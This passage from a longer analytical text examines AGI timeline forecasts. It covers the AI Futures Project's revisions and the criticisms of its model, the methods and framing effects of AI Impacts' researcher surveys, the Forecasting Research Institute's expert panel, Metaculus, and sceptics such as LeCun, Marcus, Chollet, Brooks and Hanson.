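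AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in different years. By AGI they mean a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a much more demanding standard than Legg's minimal AGI. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and still 2038 in January 2024. Their medians have changed much less since *AI 2027*. The table also gives their medians for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program.

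| Forecast made | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Not given | 2030, for the superhuman coder | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The later dates given in January 2026 came mainly from corrections to the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, using Lifland's middle values and assuming that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. About two of the five years came from reducing the effect of AI's help before that milestone. The old model had mistakenly ignored diminishing returns to research, and a bug had exaggerated how useful AI would be in the meantime. Expecting slower growth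 in chips and staff added about a year, counting the chips needed for experiments added another, and revised estimates of the time-horizon trend and other inputs added the last. Lifland had distrusted the old model enough to put his own median about two years later than its output.

The dates then moved earlier in response to evidence from new systems. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that time horizons were doubling faster than the group had assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At his new doubling time of four months, that cut alone moves the date about six months earlier.

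In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20:

5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028

The date depends heavily on the starting speed-up. A speed-up of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, would give September 2027. A speed-up of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, would give May 2029. Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave him almost the same date as methods based on time horizons and company revenue, but he had guessed the inputs to all three.

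The largest change came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave AGI, by the same definition as in the table, a 35–65% chance before 2028. Their main reason was a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, from which they inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Such a surprise is a good reason to change the forecast, but also a reason to doubt the model, which they still used for some of the new dates.

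The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were revising their views because of things they should have noticed months before, and worried that some were now overreacting.

Several press reports describe a different revision. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, states that Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2034 in January, but he moved it from 2028 to December 2030. The 2034 date was for superintelligence, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* correctly says. It apparently came from the project's website, which then displayed results for Lifland's inputs by default. Voss therefore compares the most likely year for one milestone with a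 model output for a harder one, and attributes to Kokotajlo a result based on Lifland's inputs. By the time Voss's article appeared in October 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his date forward again.

### Objections to the model

The shrinking doublings in the time-horizon method drew heavy criticism. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then all of them together, however many there are, take:

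4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 whether a superhuman coder needs to handle tasks that take six weeks or a million years. The starting point also has little effect. When one reader changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date was still around the middle of 2026.

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked the critic who had set out many of these problems and paid him $500 for the mistakes he found, but still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They argue that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must rise sharply at some point. That may be right, but it gives no reason to expect the rise this decade. Revisions in May 2025 moved the medians of Lifland's two models from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. By August 2026 the group had acknowledged that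 the method had "huge weaknesses" and gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

Another objection concerns the multipliers. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies a rule from computer engineering: the part of a job you can't speed up limits how fast the whole can go. If a share s of the work still takes as long as before, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/s. For a multiplier of 25, at most 4% of the work can remain at its old speed, or 96 minutes of a 40-hour week. The limit falls to under ten minutes for a multiplier of 250 and to just over one minute for 2,000.

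One of the forecasters answered in the comments that a superhuman AI researcher is meant to do *everything* that researchers and engineers now do to improve AI's research abilities, so no human step is left to cause a delay. But this definition makes the milestone nearly as demanding as AGI, so it is less obvious that companies will reach it much sooner than AGI. It also doesn't remove the wait for experiments. The *Takeoff Forecast* argues that laboratories can reorganise their work around whatever is scarce, and *My Takeaways From AI 2027* adds that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips.

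The group conceded part of the objection in its later model, which counts experiments as well as labour. It used the model to simulate what happens once AI does all the research, if only the AI's judgment about which experiments to run keeps improving. With Lifland's middle values, each doubling of the research speed-up then takes 20% longer than the last, so the acceleration fades unless the company gets more chips. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster instead, and better research judgment alone produces a runaway acceleration.

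Arguments like these leave some disagreement even within the group. Lifland and Kokotajlo had different dates for an automated coder, and Lifland attributed much of the remaining difference to intuition. Kokotajlo looked at the progress of coding agents and felt that 2027 or 2028 was about right, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

### Interests and inside knowledge

Sceptics also make a simpler objection, that the laboratory heads profit from the dates they give. A company that expects to build AGI in two years can more easily raise billions, hire researchers and get meetings with governments than one that expects to need thirty. The heads needn't be lying for this to matter. The selection effect in polls of AGI researchers applies to founders too, and investors probably strengthen it by preferring optimists.

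But laboratory heads also have reasons to avoid giving early dates, which invite regulation and are embarrassing if missed. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Investors will like that claim, but a company can also face lawsuits over misleading claims in an S-1. Kokotajlo's forecasts are useful evidence too, because he left OpenAI in a public dispute and still gives dates close to Altman's. He isn't entirely disinterested, since his group argues for a pause in AI development and early dates make a pause seem more urgent.

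Laboratory heads can see systems the public can't, which is the usual defence of their forecasts. But Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in 2025 that unreleased models were only about a month ahead of released ones, and probably no more than six months ahead. Such early access helps much more with predicting the next few months than with judging whether AGI will come in 2028 or 2045.

Insiders may also know how fast their own research is speeding up, which would tell them more about later years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best outside check so far. Over 11 weeks a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR, which has no models to sell, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This supports the claim that insiders knew something outsiders had missed. But Anthropic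 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of METR's reasons. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models and that its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

The AI Futures Project gives insiders' predictions a little weight for another reason. If nobody at the leading companies thought they could automate programming by 2029, that would be strong evidence that it wouldn't happen. That some do think so must therefore make it slightly more likely, even though many of their colleagues expect it later.

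Better evidence could show whether insiders' dates come from inside knowledge or self-interest. If they come from knowledge, insiders should beat well-informed outsiders when both make sealed predictions about models due in six months, and outsiders given the same access should move towards the insiders' dates. If they come mainly from self-interest, the errors should consistently be on the early side, and staff answering anonymously should give later dates than their chief executives give in public. Kokotajlo's history offers a small test. His median moved from 2029 to 2027 after he joined OpenAI in 2022, and it was still 2027 in January 2025, months after he had left. This suggests he learned something inside more than it suggests he was repeating his employer's line, though he may also have absorbed his colleagues' assumptions and kept them. On short-range predictions, *Recent AI progress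 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over 18 months in which most other forecasters underestimated progress.

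## Mid-century dates: surveys of machine-learning researchers and forecasting panels

AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of published AI researchers since 2016. Most of them aren't trying to build AGI, and they expect it much later than the laboratory heads do. In the 2023 survey, they forecast 2047 for strict HLMI, which covers every task, and 2116 for FAOL, which covers every occupation. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters surveyed in spring 2026 came out between the two.

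### The researchers' answers since 2016

AI Impacts calls its series the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It has run the survey four times, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents each time. These are the results of the first three:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2121 |
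| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The sample grew in 2023 because AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, up from two the year before. About 15% of those invited took part (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years.

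To reduce refusals like Hubert Dreyfus's, AI Impacts wrote individually to every author it could contact and obscured the topic in the invitation, according to its *FAQ*. That should have stopped people from accepting or declining because of their views on AGI, though they could still quit once they saw the questions. A sample of 2,778 keeps random error small, but it doesn't correct for any differences between the 15% who answered and the 85% who didn't.

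Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for HLMI hardly changed, so the expected wait shrank by about six years. The date then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The change in venues had no notable effect on the answers, so it doesn't seem to explain the shift.

Predictions for narrower achievements changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. The predicted dates for these tasks moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 moved later. This is partly because a task that people expect in eight years can't move forward by thirteen. But the contrast also suggests that researchers may date HLMI from a general sense of how far off it is, which an eventful year can change greatly, rather than by adding up the tasks that remain.

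AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, under a title that describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". But at least one estimate had not moved earlier. Todd reports that the median date for AI solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, compared with 2050 in the 2023 survey. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the 2023 figure comes from an average of all respondents' probability curves. OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof in the same month that the 2024 survey results were published.

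The delay in publishing kept the 2023 figures in use for a long time. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated 2047 as the date from the latest large survey, although researchers had given that date before the first reasoning models existed.

### How thousands of answers become one date

The 2047 date in the 2023 survey was derived from three pairs of a year and a probability given by each respondent. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

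Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth, lopsided curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves and published the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The surveyors had good reason to average probabilities instead of years, because a few enormous answers dominated the average of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found in the raw answers that the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

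But averaging probabilities has its own peculiarities. Suppose five people give these chances that FAOL will be possible by a certain year:

| Year | Five people's answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 0%, 0%, 1%, 4%, 95% | 20% | 1% |
| 2500 | 5%, 40%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 69% | 100% |

In this example, one enthusiast raises the mean probability for 2060 far above what most of the group believes, and two doubters pull the mean for 2500 far below it. The real answers on full automation of labor (FAOL) follow the same pattern. For 2080 and 2100, many people gave probabilities near 0% and many others near 100%, so few of them hold the moderate view that the average suggests.

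The gamma curves cause a smaller problem. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a person's points but usually not all three. When the fit was bad, the fitting method tended to match two points and ignore the third. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point, which hardly changed the overall results.

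His other changes made a large difference. He took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and he combined the HLMI and FAOL answers on the grounds that they are two versions of one question:

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

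(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, where Grace and colleagues have 2116.)

The same answers can therefore produce 2047 or 2073, depending on how the analyst handles them. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and only moderate confidence in combining the two questions. If respondents understood the questions as describing different milestones, 2073 is not an estimate of when either will be reached.

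His stronger recommendation is to show how much the experts disagree instead of quoting a single year. On his combined curves, a quarter of the experts give less than a 1% chance that full automation will be possible by 2048, and another quarter give more than 60%. The respondents may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how far their views on HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

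### What the wording does

The two ways of asking about HLMI gave very different dates. Among people who filled in the years, the aggregate reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. Among people who filled in the probabilities, it took 34 years, until 2057. The raw medians show the same gap:

| Question | Median answer, HLMI | Median answer, FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| How long until a 50% chance? | 20 years | 70 years |
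| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL)? | 50% | 10% |

Both groups were describing the same milestone, so the gap between their answers is a pure framing effect, caused only by the wording. It has appeared in every ESPAI with detailed published results. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gets more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally. The well-known 2047 forecast therefore combines one group's answer of about 2040 with the other's of about 2057.

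Forecasts have shortened since 2022, even allowing for this large framing effect. The longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was still below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much harder to explain. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI. Yet the FAOL date was more than sixty years later in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations and don't choose between them.

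One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a world war or a ban on AI might therefore give a later date for FAOL. This can't account for much of the gap. On Adamczewski's figures, HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047, but FAOL has only a 20% chance by 2051. If disruption were the whole reason:

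0.5 × (1 − chance of a disruption that prevents it) = 0.2

The chance of such a disruption within 28 years would have to be 60%, or slightly more counting the extra four years. The typical machine-learning researcher is unlikely to have been that pessimistic.

Respondents may also have thought of jobs as physical and tasks as mental, although when asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, their most common choices were mostly desk jobs. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, health care with 56 and management with 49. Respondents may instead have been estimating when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. That would make the date later, though probably by less than seventy years if the machines were also cheaper.

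The order of the questions may matter most. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, then think of a job that would take even longer to automate. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". It is unclear which date is better, because thinking through cases usually improves a judgment, but this exercise directs attention to obstacles.

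Adamczewski found that journalists and researchers have quoted the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL one. When AI Impacts first published its 2022 results, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), it gave an HLMI date of 2059 (2060 after later data cleaning) and left out the FAOL answers, openly describing the omission as biased. A sceptic could just as easily quote the FAOL date of 2116, leave out the HLMI date of 2047, and also be reporting what AI researchers said.

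### Why researchers expected a longer wait

The 2023 survey didn't ask respondents to justify their dates, but some of their other answers show where their views differ from those in *AI 2027*.

The researchers expected AI to take a long time to learn to do machine-learning research. The aggregate forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, and of being able to research and write one within 19. The second date is 2042, only five years before their date for HLMI. The argument for very early dates assumes that AI will learn to do this research early and then do most of the remaining work needed to reach HLMI. The researchers expected this ability to arrive too late to bring HLMI forward by much.

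They also had doubts about how much the automation would achieve. Respondents read a short argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. But the median estimates were only a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of HLMI and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions by then. These numbers were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so ChatGPT apparently had no effect on them, although it did change researchers' forecasts of when HLMI would arrive.

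Another set of questions asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. Anyone who believes this has little reason to expect millions of automated researchers sharing the same chips to speed up progress greatly. The evidence is weak, however, because so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

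Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. That gap is nearly as large as the shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023, and differences in the evidence available on each continent probably don't explain it.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. Superforecasters, who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public also take part. The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI.

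The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times what the professional would cost. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise if people improve with AI's help.

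A system that was superb at law, medicine and programming but mediocre at teaching would not meet the definition. Neither would one that a laboratory kept for its own use, as happens with the most important systems in the *AI 2027* scenario. But the definition doesn't require robotics, and in this respect it is much easier to meet than HLMI or FAOL.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Panel members also said when they expected it *if* it arrived by then, and the median expert's answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's summary gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to misread as a 50% chance by that year. The 20% of cases in which AGI doesn't arrive this century have to be counted as well:

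chance by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

To find the year with a 50% chance overall, the conditional probability has to be higher:

0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%

That lies halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between those years:

2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50) ÷ (75 − 50) = 2057.5

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance overall |
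|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

So the panel's 50% date, comparable with those from other forecasts, is about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. If their uncertainty is distributed similarly, their overall 50% date is around 2054.

These conversions are approximate, because the product of two medians needn't be the median of the products. In a hypothetical panel of three, Ann gives a 95% chance before 2100 and a conditional median of 2040, Bob gives 60% and 2050, and Carol gives 80% and 2070. The group's medians are 80% and 2050, which suggests a 40% chance by 2050. But Bob's chance by 2050 is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, Ann's is above 47%, and Carol's is below 40% and could easily be 20%, which would make the median of the three 30%. An exact figure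 would require each member's pair of answers.

Panel members forecast the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that a system meeting the definition exists, which may differ from the year such a system arrives. This avoids the need for a test that nobody has, but the date then includes the time experts take to be convinced. If a qualifying system came out in 2040 and the panel took three years to agree, the correct answer would be 2043. A majority could also agree too early, if an impressive product persuades people who haven't checked it against every occupation.

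The institute had already run into trouble with a similar question. In an earlier wave, it asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a slow, moderate or rapid path, and then presented the answers as the chances of each path. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that a forecaster could be nearly certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, because people disagree. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute then changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question avoids that mistake because the chance that a majority will agree is a real probability, though it is still a probability about opinion.

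### Where the panel expects the delay

The panel's other forecasts from the same weeks make 2057 look less like general scepticism. The median expert thought that by 2030 an AI model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The experts therefore expected AI to do a full day's programming fairly reliably about 27 years before they saw an even chance of recognised AGI. Kokotajlo and Lifland, by contrast, expect AGI within about three years of an automated coder. The panel evidently thought AI would take much longer to master other desk jobs than software, or doubted that anyone would offer an AI that could do them at an acceptable price.

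The experts also expected large effects without AGI. The institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average they gave a 24% chance to level 9, comparable to agriculture, and 11% to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. These add up to 35%, while their median chance of AGI by 2040 was a little over 20%. Comparing an average with a median is rough, but many of them must have thought that AI could matter as much as farming while falling short of the 90th percentile in some professions.

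The institute had asked the same question nine months before. Since then the expected level had risen by 0.20 among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters, and barely at all among the public. Most people (74%) had stayed within one level of their old answer. The superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records in other fields, had also become the group with the earlier AGI date.

### Tournaments and forecasting sites

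Superforecasters used to expect AGI much later. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and specialists debated the century's risks in teams and then gave probabilities. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2077.

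Four years later, superforecasters gave a 40% chance by 2047. The people and the definitions differ, and one philosopher may be easier or harder to convince than a panel. But the LEAP definition is not lenient, so the change of question probably does not explain why the chance of AGI by mid-century roughly doubled. The tournament ended just before ChatGPT came out, and ESPAI's respondents revised their own forecast by 13 years over the following year.

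Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, have moved furthest. Its best-known AGI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges, do well in exams across many subjects, solve job-interview programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. In 2020 the users' median forecast was roughly fifty years away, but by early 2025 it was about 2031. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also places the central estimates of prediction markets, where people bet on the answer, in the 2030s.

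The Metaculus date is some twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' date. The difference in milestones can explain part of the gap, because passing Metaculus's four tests is easier than matching the best tenth of every desk profession. It can't explain all of it, because the Metaculus milestone requires manual dexterity and the LEAP milestone doesn't. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and volunteers who return for years to a question about AGI are probably more like the crowd at an AGI conference than like the 2,778 researchers who opened an email without knowing its topic.

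## The case that AGI is further off than its builders say

Most of the machine-learning researchers who answered these surveys expect a longer wait than the laboratory heads do, but few have had to give reasons. A few well-known scientists have argued publicly for years for a longer wait. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and François Chollet each think that language models lack something general intelligence needs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks demonstrations lead people to misjudge machines. The economist Robin Hanson prefers to ask how far each part of AI has come and how long that took. Only some of the five have argued that AGI is decades away, though people often quote all of them as evidence for it.

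### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that a system trained mainly on text learns how people describe the world, and that these descriptions omit most of what a small child knows about it. People rarely write that a cup pushed off a table will fall, or that a rope can pull a box but can't push it.

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* takes its title from his favourite comparison. A rough calculation shows the quantities involved. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves carry something like one byte a second each:

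16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at about four bytes each, was trained on half as much data as the child has seen, and one trained on 40 trillion tokens was trained on more. Children born blind also miss nearly all of this visual data and still grow up with ordinary human intelligence, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most. LeCun's argument about the kind of data is stronger, because a child pushes a cup, sees what happens, and so learns what its own actions cause.

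He also objects to the way language models produce answers, one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000. But the formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Models trained to reason at length often correct mistakes, so the objection is much weaker than it was in 2023.

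LeCun wants to build "world models", which predict what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. His designs compress each scene of a video into an abstract description and predict the next description rather than every pixel, so they can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. Before moving, a robot with such a model could compare plans by predicting where each would lead.

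Yann LeCun left Meta, according to The Next Web, because it spent 2025 trying to catch up on language models in the belief that scale alone would deliver human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that an industry with hundreds of billions invested was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". His alternative, world models, is at an early stage. He has indicated that AMI may have no product for about five years, and FutureSearch gives only a 21% chance that a world model will beat the best language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

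### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. A person who has seen 1010 and 0110 copied exactly will copy 1111 as 1111, but the network produced 1110.

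This happened because training changes a connection in proportion to the signal coming through it. The last input had always been 0, so the connections leading from it never changed, and the network learned only that its last output should be 0. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which can apply a rule such as "copy each digit" to any number.

Today's language models would not fail in quite this way, because they apply the same learned operations at every position in a text, and their training data is so large that few questions fall wholly outside it. The disagreement is about whether subtler versions of the failure remain, and whether companies can train them away as fast as users find them. Marcus thinks they can't, and his September post, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), lists things that people usually manage and machines still don't, starting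 with not making things up.

That post was a reply to Musk, who had just predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In April 2024 Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars both times and got no reply. He also says AI has solved "approximately zero" of ten challenges he set in late 2024. That is debatable, because one challenge was to translate written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and OpenAI's Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof.

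Marcus's predictions with specific dates are more modest than his tone. In his predictions for 2026, he ruled out AGI that year or in 2027. This contradicts the AI Futures Project, which gives AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, but is compatible with Demis Hassabis's forecast of late 2028 to late 2029.

In a post on X, Marcus even wrote that if the field had done everything he proposed in a 2020 paper, "we might actually have reached AGI by now". The paper called for hybrid systems, large stores of knowledge, explicit reasoning and internal models of how situations develop. His remark suggests that he sees the missing work as a matter of years, at least for a field that takes it seriously. Goertzel likewise forecast that AGI would follow quickly if people worked on the right things. Marcus also thinks the field has begun this work. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with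 Will Wilson*, a 2026 interview, he argues, as Goertzel does, that the big companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods in products such as Claude Code. If he is right, the limits of *pure* language models are a weaker guide each year to what those companies will build.

Chollet, a software engineer who designed the ARC puzzles, makes a related distinction. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence, for him, is how efficiently a system turns what it has into new skills. Much simplified, and averaged over many tasks:

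intelligence ∝ difficulty of the new task ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs with equal built-in knowledge end up playing a new card game equally well, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure because it needed much less practice. ARC applies this idea by giving each puzzle its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples, so that practising on old puzzles should help as little as possible.

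In 2024 Chollet said that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Voss found the remark circulating again in 2026. Chollet's argument is strongest for definitions of AGI that require learning, and matters less for HLMI or FAOL. If a company can afford ten million practice runs for every job that people now do, a system that learns slowly could in principle automate all of those jobs and would struggle only when they changed.

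### Demonstrations and dependable machines

Brooks, who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that we can infer too much from a program's performance. When a person looks at a photograph and says that people are playing Frisbee in a park, we can safely assume that the person also knows roughly how big a Frisbee is and whether one can eat it. We assume the same about a program that labels the photograph correctly, but we may be quite wrong. One participant at AGI-09 had a similar worry about machines passing third-grade exams.

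He also argues that getting from a demonstration to a dependable product takes much longer than engineers expect. In 1987 a van developed by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns steered itself along an empty motorway at more than 90 kilometres an hour. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, 33 years later. Most of the intervening work went into rare situations, such as a mattress in the road or a policeman waving traffic through a red light.

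Only some of the causes of the delay in self-driving cars would also delay AGI. A car that can't handle a policeman's signals lacks an ability, and this should count against it under any sensible definition of AGI. If the car can drive safely and is waiting for permits and factories, the ability already exists. Software also spreads much faster than cars, since a company can give millions of customers a new model on the same day.

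When Marcus asked Brooks in 2026 about Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots, Brooks called it a "hallucination" and said that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. That is a good reason to expect a long wait for full automation of labor (FAOL), which includes plumbing and nursing, but it has no bearing on Shane Legg's minimal AGI, which doesn't need a body.

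### How far each field has come

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI and was struck by how much was still left to do. He asked a few people with twenty years in the field what share of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. They said about 5–10%, as he had guessed himself, with no noticeable acceleration. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, then extrapolated:

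years left = 20 ÷ share covered − 20

An answer of 10% progress in 20 years implies another 180 years at the same speed, and an answer of 5% implies another 380. Hanson concluded that, if its speed didn't change, AI probably had "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

Robin Hanson kept asking specialists until 2017 how far their fields had moved toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. He asked them to judge each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't pick out, in hindsight, the areas that had gone well. Melanie Mitchell said 5% of the way for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at under 1%. Two experts on constraint satisfaction (for example, finding a timetable that breaks none of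 a list of rules) thought machines had already matched or passed people there twenty years before.

The method has real attractions. AI Impacts points out that it asks experts about the past of their own speciality, which they know, and not about the future of AI in general, which nobody does. It should also reduce the optimism that people feel about projects they are still working on. Turning twenty years of memories into a percentage is hard, however, and the assumption of constant speed does most of the work. The table shows how many years would remain if progress had instead been speeding up all along and continued to do so:

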